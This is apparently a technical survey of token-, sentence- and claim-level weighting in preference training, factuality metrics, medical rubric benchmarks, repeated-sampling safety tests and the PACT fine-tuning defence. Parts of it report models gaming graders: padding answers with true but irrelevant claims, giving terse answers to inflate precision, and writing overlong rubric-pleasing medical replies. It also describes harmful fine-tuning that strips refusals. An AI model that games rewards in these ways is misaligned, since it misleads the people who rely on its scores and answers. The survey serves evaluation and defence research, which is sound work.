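Their 2024 method, DPO-BMC, makes two changes. First, GPT-4 rewrites the rejected reply, correcting only what is wrong and using the chosen reply as a guide. The corrected version replaces the original chosen reply, so the pair differs mainly where it matters. Second, each token that differs between the two gets extra weight:

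$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, \delta\right)$$

All other tokens keep a weight of 1, so a common opening still cancels. With $\delta = 3$, the best value in their tests, a differing token gets a weight between 2 and 4. Improbable tokens get the highest weights because Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage usually has a low probability, while the tokens after it, which mostly continue the mistake, have higher ones. But a one-word error that the model rates as probable gets the smallest increase. If the model gives "day" a probability of 0.97, its weight is 2.03, about half that of a wrong word at 0.05.

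| | Question answering | Maths | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| New weights only | 62.5% | 48.8% | 17.7% |
| Rewritten pairs only | 63.4% | 49.1% | 20.6% |
| Both (DPO-BMC) | 65.1% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Rewriting the pairs helped more than changing the weights, so collecting pairs with fewer irrelevant differences may be more worthwhile. Rewriting also adds knowledge from a stronger model, although Llama3-70B worked almost as well as GPT-4. Similar replies are not enough by themselves. When the original pairs were split into six equal groups by similarity, the most similar group produced the worst DPO model.

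### Training on the top 30%

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces another method, SePO, which first trains a small model with DPO and uses its log ratios to score every token. A larger model then learns from only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each chosen reply and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one.

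The scores are one of many ways to divide a reply's reward among its tokens. Preference labels apply to whole replies, so they constrain only the total reward, which stays the same if some of it moves from one token to the next. In the theory behind DPO, a token's log ratio measures how much that token changes the whole reply's expected reward. The log ratio is therefore similar to the drop measured by resampling, if the small model has learned its task well.

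On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, SePO raised the win rate of LLaMA2-Chat-13B from 12.0% to 15.5%, while DPO raised it to 13.5%. SePO did less well in maths and coding, where it beat every rival in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that leaving out tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

SePO's gain over DPO may have little to do with selection, because SePO also divides by length and drops the reference model. On LLaMA2-Chat-7B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 14.8% when SePO used half of the tokens and stayed at about 14.7% when it used more, so leaving out the other half evidently neither helped nor hurt. Selection looked more useful with an older, lower-quality dataset, where SePO improved the 13-billion-parameter model while four methods that used every token made it worse.

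Selecting tokens can also stop a shared opening from canceling out. If the scores in the methotrexate table came from SePO's small model, SePO would select "week" and "once" in the chosen reply, and "day" and "it" in the rejected one. Training would then raise the probability of "once" and lower that of "it", even though both words are in the opening that the replies share.

### A database query with one wrong column

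In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each prompt, and programs can check each reply against several criteria. A reply's *advantage* on one criterion is how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average for that prompt. Standard methods give every token in the reply the same advantage.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that writes database queries. One query has the right format and runs without an error, but returns the wrong result because it selects the wrong column. Suppose its advantages are +0.5 for format, +0.7 for running and −0.9 for the result. They add up to +0.3, so giving every token this total would reward all of them, including the name of the wrong column.

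Their method, MRTPO, finds the tokens relevant to each criterion by replaying the finished query through the model under two contexts. One context contains the information used to check all the criteria, such as the required format and a correct query. The other leaves out the information for one criterion, $k$. At each token $t$, MRTPO compares the resulting next-token distributions, $p_t$ and $p_t^{\setminus k}$, by their *Jensen–Shannon distance*:

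$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t^{\setminus k} \,\|\, m_t)\Big)}, \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_t + p_t^{\setminus k}\big)$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Suppose the model gives the wrong column "age" a probability of 0.9 and the right column "name" 0.1, and seeing the correct query reverses these numbers. The distance is then 0.73. The distance is 0 at a word like "FROM", where the model's probabilities are the same in both contexts.

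Half of each advantage stays uniform and half follows the distance, relative to its average $\bar q_k$ over the reply:

$$w_{k,t} = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

If "age" has six times the average distance for the result and half the average for the other two criteria, its weights are 3.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Its total credit before the final rescaling is then −2.25 instead of +0.3. If "FROM" has no distance for the result and an average distance for the other two, its total credit is +0.75.

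The method works like a context test that adds information, so it can expose a confident mistake that entropy would miss. For example, a model that gives "day" a probability of 0.97 should give it far less once the context states that the patient takes the drug weekly, but somebody has to supply that fact.

On six query benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 71.55% with uniform credit to 73.15% with MRTPO. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each reply, accuracy fell to 71.03%, so the gain depended on which tokens got the credit. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points after training on prompts with five to thirteen requirements. On software tool calls, which had only two criteria, final accuracy was close to that of uniform credit, though the model learned the format much sooner. The replays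 made each training step 10% to 20% slower.

MRTPO locates the relevant tokens only roughly. For the criterion that checks the result, the selected columns received 10% of the total distance, about twice their share of the tokens. The experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and criteria that a program can check. The method has not been tested with rewards from a language model that grades against a rubric, or with preference pairs, which normally come without an explanation of what was wrong.

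### Scoring sentences

A single token is often too small a unit to judge. "Day" is harmless in most sentences, and it is the whole instruction "Take 15 mg once a day" that endangers the patient. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. They define the reward of sentence $c_i$ as the change in the score when the sentence is added:

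$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

If every sentence has the same weight, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the final score minus the score of the prompt. Both replies have the same prompt, so the method reduces to an ordinary reward model. To avoid this, Qiu and colleagues learn a weight for each sentence. These weights depend on the whole reply, so the contributions of an opening sentence that both replies share may no longer cancel exactly.

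The sentence-level reward model was 2.7 points more accurate on RewardBench than one trained on whole replies. Chatbots trained with its sentence rewards won 58.5% of comparisons against chatbots trained with whole-reply rewards and 53.4% against those trained with token rewards. After adjusting for length, the win rate against whole-reply rewards falls to 51.4%, while the win rate against token rewards rises to 62.8%. The advantage over token rewards therefore looks real, but length may explain most of the advantage over whole-reply rewards.

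Sentence rewards also need a model trained to produce them. An ordinary reward model learns only from complete replies, so its scores for unfinished ones are unreliable. When the researchers used the differences between such a model's scores at successive sentence ends as rewards, the resulting chatbot lost 76.5% of comparisons with their own.

### Penalising the whole of a bad reply

All of these methods can reduce the penalty on some parts of a bad reply, which is risky if they misjudge which parts are at fault. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk when training models to answer questions about images. It gives extra credit to tokens in a good answer that depend on both the image and the question, but applies the full penalty to every token in a bad answer.

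That rule is sensible when no single token is to blame, as in the flattering assessment of a business plan. Its effect is unproven, though. Redistributing the credit in good answers raised average accuracy from 56.40% to 57.14% on four datasets, but both versions kept the full penalty for bad answers, so the comparison doesn't test the rule. SePO provides some evidence against it. For its smallest LLaMA model, penalising 90% of the tokens in rejected replies gave worse results than penalising 10% in four of five settings.

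Weighting tokens differently in good and bad answers also affects the words they share. Suppose four good answers with an advantage of +1 and four bad ones with −1 are equally long and all begin "The image shows". With uniform credit, the advantages on those words add up to zero, much as a shared opening cancels in DPO. If the words get a weight of 0.5 in the good answers and 1 in the bad ones, the weighted advantages add up to −2, and training makes a harmless opening less likely. MRTPO limits both this imbalance and the damage from penalizing the wrong word by using the same formula for credit and blame and keeping at least half of the uniform penalty on every token.

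## Grading long answers by claims and benchmarks by prompts

Averages over claims or prompts can hide failures much as averages over tokens do. One dangerous claim may barely lower the score of a long answer, and the same is true of one dangerous reply in a benchmark.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, introduced a widely used version of claim-by-claim grading. They asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into atomic claims, annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in reply $y$ and $C$ is the source, the reply's score is

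$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each and scored 58.3%. For all three chatbots, claims later in a biography were less accurate, which a single score doesn't show.

Min and colleagues graded individual claims because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Giving zero to any text with an error would also give a biography that is two-thirds right the same score as one that is 10% right.

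The formula assumes that all claims are equally important, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption is reasonable for biographies, where a wrong film credit matters about as much as a wrong award, but not for medical advice. Suppose an answer about methotrexate makes 30 claims and gets only the dose wrong. The table compares this answer with three variants.

| Answer | Correct claims | All claims | Score |
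|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 29 | 30 | 96.7% |
| Wrong dose, plus 30 trivial true claims | 59 | 60 | 98.3% |
| Right dose, two wrong historical dates | 28 | 30 | 93.3% |
| Dose left out | 29 | 29 | 100% |

The only answer that gives the patient the right dose gets the lowest score. If one of an answer's $T$ claims is wrong, the answer scores $1 - 1/T$, so adding true claims raises the score even if no one needs them. This is the dilution formula with $f = 1/T$.

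Leaving out the dose gives a perfect score because FActScore measures only precision, which doesn't account for missing claims. A later measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, checks them against web search results, and combines precision with a form of recall. If $S$ claims are supported, recall is $\min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is a fixed number of claims, typically the median for a group of models. With $K = 20$, all four answers in the table get full recall, because recall depends on how many claims are supported and not on whether they include the ones the answer needed.

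### Padding with true claims

In the human evaluation, annotators marked claims that were irrelevant to the prompt, and these claims earned no credit in the reported scores. Automatic graders often omit this step. VeriScore's developers left it out because they found that an earlier tool's relevance check also removed many legitimate claims.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* while trying to reproduce five methods for training models to be more truthful. VeriScore gave credit for irrelevant or repeated claims. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4–7 percentage points on biographies and by 11–15 points on general prompts for all the models that wrote long answers. Those figures are upper limits, because two people who checked the filter judged only 55% of the removed claims to be irrelevant. The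 true drops may be closer to half as large.

The filter also changed which model scored best. On general prompts, a model trained with FactGRPO had the highest precision before filtering, at 62.4% compared with 61.8% for the untrained model. After filtering, its precision was 47.1%, below the untrained model's 49.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a developer choosing by score would have picked a different model after filtering.

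FactGRPO comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage this, they designed a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}]$$

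The first part measures precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to penalise irrelevant answers. The first part alone still favours padding, since adding 30 trivial claims to the answer with the wrong dose raises its score from 0.935 to 0.967.

Amatya and colleagues found that the full reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the relevance term had little influence. A model can therefore increase its reward by adding such claims, but the model they trained did not clearly do so. They trained it for only a tenth of the published amount, and irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, the lowest share among the models that wrote long answers. The Leon Wildes answer is better evidence that training can produce this kind of padding.

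A model can also raise its precision by saying very little. Another of the five methods produced one-sentence biographies that averaged 0.6 claims each, and these had the highest precision.

Padding can raise scores from other kinds of graders too. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that adding harmless, empty sentences to summaries raised their scores on most automatic measures. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the summary directly, was much less susceptible. But when the source text contradicted what the judge had learned in training, it preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, versus 0.2% otherwise.

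### Selecting informative claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, proposed removing padding before the claims are checked. Their method, Core, gives each claim $c$ a weight based on how surprising it is:

$$w(c) = \min_{h} \big(-\log p(c \mid h)\big)$$

Each $h$ is a statement that is true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists", and a trained model estimates the probability. If "he has a job" has a probability of 0.95, its weight is 0.05. If "he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11" has a probability of 0.001, its weight is 6.9.

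Core then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight, with $x_i = 1$ for a selected claim and 0 for any other:

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{such that } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever one of claims } i, j \text{ implies the other}$$

The condition removes repetition. "He was a pilot" follows from the Apollo 11 claim, so only one of the two can count. Core also drops claims that follow from the obvious statements. It requires a minimum share of the selected claims to be faithful to the text they came from.

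To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write trivial or repetitive text. They scored biographies with FActScore and medical answers with a similar measure based on web searches.

| | Biographies | Biographies with Core | Medical answers | Medical answers with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Trivial text | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
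| Repetitive text | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |

Without Core, the model gained 29 points on biographies by writing trivial text. With Core, that text scored well below the ordinary biographies.

Core solves only part of the problem. Ideally, it would remove the 30 trivial claims from the padded methotrexate answer and bring the score back to 96.7%, but the dose would still be one claim among 30. Surprise is also different from importance or relevance. Facts about immigration law are informative, so Core needs its optional relevance check to exclude them from an answer about Leon Wildes. Users can replace the weights with their own, but then someone has to decide which claims matter.

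### True claims in a false paragraph

A paragraph can be false even when every claim in it is true. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that he was born in 1936, which is true of a swimmer with that name, and that he died in 1970, which is true of a figure in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim about one of the two men, so the FActScore is 100% even though the person described never existed.

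The error in this failure lies in a connection between claims, which the grader misses because it checks them one at a time. Dilution can't explain the failure, because no individual claim is wrong and so no choice of weights would lower the score.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group $A_{y,i}$ and checks the whole group against that page, $C_i^*$:

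$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_i \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i^*]$$

Annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. Every prompt used a name shared by several people and included passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

| | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
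| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama copied sentences accurately but was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. Because they chose ambiguous names, these score gaps don't measure how often models merge people in ordinary use. The same failure could be dangerous if a chatbot combined one patient's allergies with the prescription of another patient who has the same name.

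D-FActScore doesn't cover other false connections. Chiang and Lee give the example of a statement that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

### Weighted criteria in medicine

Graders can give important points more weight by using a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and 10 points. Criteria with negative points describe bad behaviour. If $z_j$ is 1 when criterion $j$ applies to a reply and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its points, the reply's score is

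$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some of the criteria for a user whose neck hurts from looking at a phone. A reply gets 9 points for direct advice on posture and relief, and 6 for advice to text less and call more. It loses 5 if it doesn't recommend professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. If these were the only criteria, a reply with both kinds of advice but no warning would score 10/15, or 67%. A reply with the posture advice and the warning, but nothing about texting, would score 9/15, or 60%. The reply without the warning scores higher because the texting advice adds more points than the missing warning takes away.

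The average also depends on how negative scores are handled. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official method as averaging the replies' scores and then limiting the average to between 0 and 1. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead limits each reply's score before averaging. If one reply scores 0.9 and a harmful one scores −0.5, the first method gives 0.20 and the second gives 0.45, because the second raises the harmful reply's score to 0, the same as a useless reply's.

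Moderate weights may change very little. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives medical safety and numerical accuracy 1.25 times the weight it gives five other qualities. On a scale from 0 to 2, the gap between two systems in one judge's scores was 0.103 with these weights and 0.109 with equal ones.

The stated weights can also differ from the effective ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad replies more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.5 for a safety criterion with the same weight. Meeting the first criterion then raises the total eight times as much as meeting the safety criterion.

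### Should one critical failure veto the total?

A veto prevents the good parts of a reply from offsetting a critical failure. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for clinical advice, sets the score to zero if a reply contains one critical error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a training reward to zero if a reply fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

Other designs limit the penalty to part of the score. In *AI Consilium* (2026), an invented clinical fact reduces the accuracy criterion to zero but doesn't affect the other criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), which grades the safety of AI agents, gives a penalty score to the whole group of criteria in which the agent breaks a strict rule. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) makes the credit for a criterion depend on whether the reply meets the criteria on which that criterion builds. For example, a reply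 might get credit for explaining how to use an adrenaline injector only if it has recognised the allergic emergency.

The best evidence that ordinary sums cause harm comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The study trained Qwen3-4B to earn points on medical rubrics, then had a language model score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score on detailed criteria like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training did not use, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

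| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, all or nothing | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

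Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

The study also tested how edits to the untrained model's answers changed the reward. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. A model could therefore omit the most important advice, mention an extra item, and still earn a higher reward.

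These results support changing how rubrics combine criteria, but they don't show that a veto is the best change. Partial credit within groups did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. So did a single overall judgement of the unchanged list, an option that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had already described. No version came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. The problem also depends on the subject, since training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in creative writing.

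A veto can hinder training by removing the differences in reward that a model learns from. When the study put all the criteria in one all-or-nothing group, every reply received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets it compared, and coverage fell to 33.5.

Vetoes also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose 2% of replies are dangerous, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In 1,000 replies, it will correctly set 18 scores to zero and wrongly do the same to 49. *ProMedical* (2026) reports that one existing medical model caught only 50.8% of safety violations. The paper's own detector did much better, with an F1 score (which combines missed violations and false alarms) of 89%.

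An evaluation, unlike training, doesn't need to combine everything into one number. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) suggest a separate flag for critical safety errors, which good scores elsewhere can't cancel. The other scores remain available for studying what went wrong. The researchers haven't tested the rubric yet, but a hospital would learn more from "average score 82%, critical errors in 3% of replies" than from a combined score of 80%. Evaluators can also correct a mistaken flag without recalculating the other scores.

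### Unequal topics in a benchmark

Benchmarks average over prompts, so the most common kind of prompt can dominate the result. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a measure called *Harmony* to detect this. They first sort the questions into $k$ groups according to how similarly a model spreads its probabilities over possible answers. If group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$, and its overall accuracy is $\mu$, then

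$$p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}, \qquad K_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right), \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The constant $b$ depends on how much the accuracies usually vary, and is at least 0.02. Harmony is 1 when the groups have equal sizes and equal accuracies. It falls when one group is much larger than the others or when accuracies are far from the overall accuracy.

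Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and can hide how well a model does in physics, chemistry or geography. Suppose biology makes up 80% of a test and four other subjects make up 5% each. A model that gets 95% in biology and 60% in the other subjects scores 88% overall, ahead of a model that gets 85% in every subject. If all five subjects counted equally, the first model would score 67% and the second 85%. Harmony is almost 0 for the first model and 0.48 for the second.

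When the researchers removed very similar questions, accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony. They also tracked two OLMo 2 models through training. After an early dip, Harmony rose steadily while average accuracy barely improved, so the average did not show that the models were performing more evenly.

However, Harmony is poor at detecting rare but serious failures because it weights each group by size. Suppose a safety benchmark has nine groups of 110 harmful requests each and one group of ten requests about nerve gas. A model that refuses 99% of the requests in every group has a Harmony of 0.97. If it instead answers all ten nerve gas requests, Harmony falls only to 0.95. A table of results for each group would show the failure if the groups separate the dangerous requests from the rest.

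### Sampling the same prompt many times

Most benchmarks also use only one or a few replies per prompt. Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If each reply fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a prompt produces an unsafe reply 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one is 3% in three replies and 63% in 100. Three safe replies are therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe. At 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above 63%, while 100 safe replies rule out rates above 3%.

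In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts. The first test used three replies per prompt at *temperature* 0, the setting with the least randomness. The second used 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Under repeated sampling, the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two. Some prompts that had looked safe sometimes produced failures, even at temperature 0.

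In a separate test of one small model, with 100 replies per prompt, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

The expected share of failures is the same for one reply as for 100, so Broadwater's conclusion that testing with few samples systematically underestimates the failure rate is too strong. More samples make the estimate more precise and raise the chance of discovering that a particular prompt can fail. The scoring may also explain part of the contrast with benchmark scores, since the benchmark-style test gave half credit for refusals or partial compliance.

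An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose models E and F both fail 1% of the time on average, but E fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while F always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the others. If someone picks a prompt at random and tries it 100 times, the chance of at least one failure is 63% for E but only 1% for F. A user who keeps retrying can eventually get a harmful answer from E to any request. F is easier to repair, because it always fails on the same prompts.

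Broadwater's first test suggests that many real failures resemble F's. No failures occurred in 81.7% of the combinations of model and prompt, and the average failure rate was 14.4%, so the remaining 18.3% must have failed in about 79% of their replies. For a model that fails this way, putting the average rate into the formula would greatly overstate the risk of retrying a random prompt.

### When the mean failure rate is the right number

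A company that knows what its users ask may want to estimate the total harm from its chatbot. If it receives $N$ requests, of which a share $q_c$ belongs to category $c$, and each failure in that category does harm $h_c$ on average, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = N\sum_c q_c\,p_c\,h_c$$

If all failures are equally harmful, the expected total harm is the number of requests times the mean failure rate times the harm per failure. A million requests with a failure rate of 0.01% produce an expected 100 failures. The expected number is the same whether failures are spread out or concentrated in a few prompts, because expected values add up even when events are not independent. A plain mean is therefore the right failure rate to use, as long as the test prompts match the real requests.

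When some failures are much worse than others, the mean should be weighted by harm. Suppose one request in 1,000 is severe, and a failure on it does 10,000 times as much harm as a failure on a minor request.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, minor requests | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate, severe requests | 1% | 0.1% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected harm per million requests | 109,990 | 29,980 |

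Model H fails twice as often as G but does about a quarter of the harm. The failure rate on severe requests is hard to measure from ordinary traffic, since a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about ten severe ones. A tester would get a better estimate by sampling severe requests separately and then applying the weights.

Expected harm is less useful when a single failure does most of the damage. Once a model has given out working instructions for a nerve agent, people can copy them, and a second leak adds little harm, so the chance of at least one leak matters more than the expected number. If 1,000 people a day ask for the instructions and each request independently has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the expected number of leaks is 0.01 a day, but the chance of at least one within a year is 97%. Attackers can raise that chance by looking for the prompts that work best,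 and an average over ordinary requests doesn't measure how often those prompts succeed.

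## Reweighting the positions that carry the decision

An evaluator can weight tokens by importance, just as a company can weight failures by harm. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and $w_i \ge 0$ is its weight, the *weighted mean* is

$$\bar\ell_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Equal weights give the plain mean. Weights of 1 for selected tokens and 0 for the rest give an average over the selected tokens only. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes LongPPL in this form. Soft weights lie between the two, as in the softmax-weighted loss for monitors.

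Soft weights can come from a formula or from human judgement. *ARCA* (2026) describes three training formulas, which measure how surprising a token was, how much it reduced the model's uncertainty about what comes next, and how far the model's predictions there have moved from a reference model's. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), which covers air traffic control messages, bases its training weights on consequences. Altitudes, headings, call signs and runways get the highest weights, while radio frequencies and speeds get lower ones.

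Moderate weights only partly undo dilution. In one of the air traffic tasks, each token of the model's risk rating has a weight of 2 and each token of its explanation has a weight of 0.5. If the rating takes 2 tokens and the explanation 98, the rating gets 7.5% of the total weight, compared with 2% under equal weights.

### The cost in sample size

Suppose the losses vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, and someone fixed the weights in advance. The standard error of the weighted mean is then

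$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The *effective sample size*, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same precision. Selecting 10 tokens out of 1,000 leaves $10^2/10 = 10$ observations.

The table applies this to the difference in loss between two models on a text of 1,000 tokens. The difference averages 1 on ten critical tokens and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 on every token.

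| Weights | Effective sample size | Expected difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 50 on critical tokens, 1 elsewhere | 85 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 3.1 |
| 1 on critical tokens, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 3.2 |

Selection improves the ratio enough here to justify the smaller sample, but soft weights do almost as well and still register failures on the other tokens. Selection also has to be accurate. If only one of the ten selected tokens were critical, the ratio would fall back to 0.3, no better than the plain mean.

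Ten tokens give a 95% interval of about ±0.6. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 384 critical tokens, or 39 such texts.

Tokens from the same text are rarely independent, which further reduces the precision of an average over them. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* computed LongPPL from 3,920 key tokens in 49 government reports, or 80 per report. If losses within a report had a correlation of 0.1, the average loss over those tokens would be only as precise as one over $3{,}920/(1 + 79 \times 0.1) = 440$ independent tokens.

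Key tokens are also unevenly spread across documents. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), they made up 1.42% of all tokens, but the number per document ranged from 6 to 7,127. The study took a single average over all key tokens, which avoids unstable scores for documents with very few. However, this gives the document with the most key tokens as much weight as nearly 1,200 documents with six each.

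### PACT: protecting 50 words during fine-tuning

Companies often *fine-tune* a chat model, or train it further on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's refusals. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence called PACT that keeps certain words' probabilities near their original values.

To choose the words, they had a chat model reply to harmful questions. They then compared the probability that the chat model and its base version gave to every word $v$ in the vocabulary at each position:

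$$d(v) = \text{average over questions and positions of } \big[p_{\text{chat}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v)\big]$$

The 50 words with the highest $d(v)$ become the *safety tokens*. During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions for these words close to those of the original chat model, with more weight on words with a higher $d(v)$.

The original model is a poor reference for continuing a harmful answer, because the harmful text makes it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in the original model's predictions when it is given the reply so far without the question.

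Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench safety benchmark that got an unsafe reply.

| Method | Maths accuracy | Attack success after maths | News-sorting accuracy | Attack success after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
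| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Constrained SFT | 56.0% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 45.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7% | 44.5% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| AsFT | 80.5% | 48.0% | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Constrained SFT comes from Qi and colleagues' work on shallow alignment and mainly protects the first few tokens of a reply. Safe LoRA and AsFT restrict how the model's parameters can change. PACT was much safer than all three and lost little accuracy, although training took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

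The word list explains only part of this success. Wang and colleagues added PACT's parts one at a time on the news task:

| Version | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on all words | 73.0% | 36.7% |
| Penalty on the 50 safety tokens only | 69.0% | 25.9% |
| Plus weights | 51.5% | 18.9% |
| Plus predictions made without the question | 10.5% | 6.7% |
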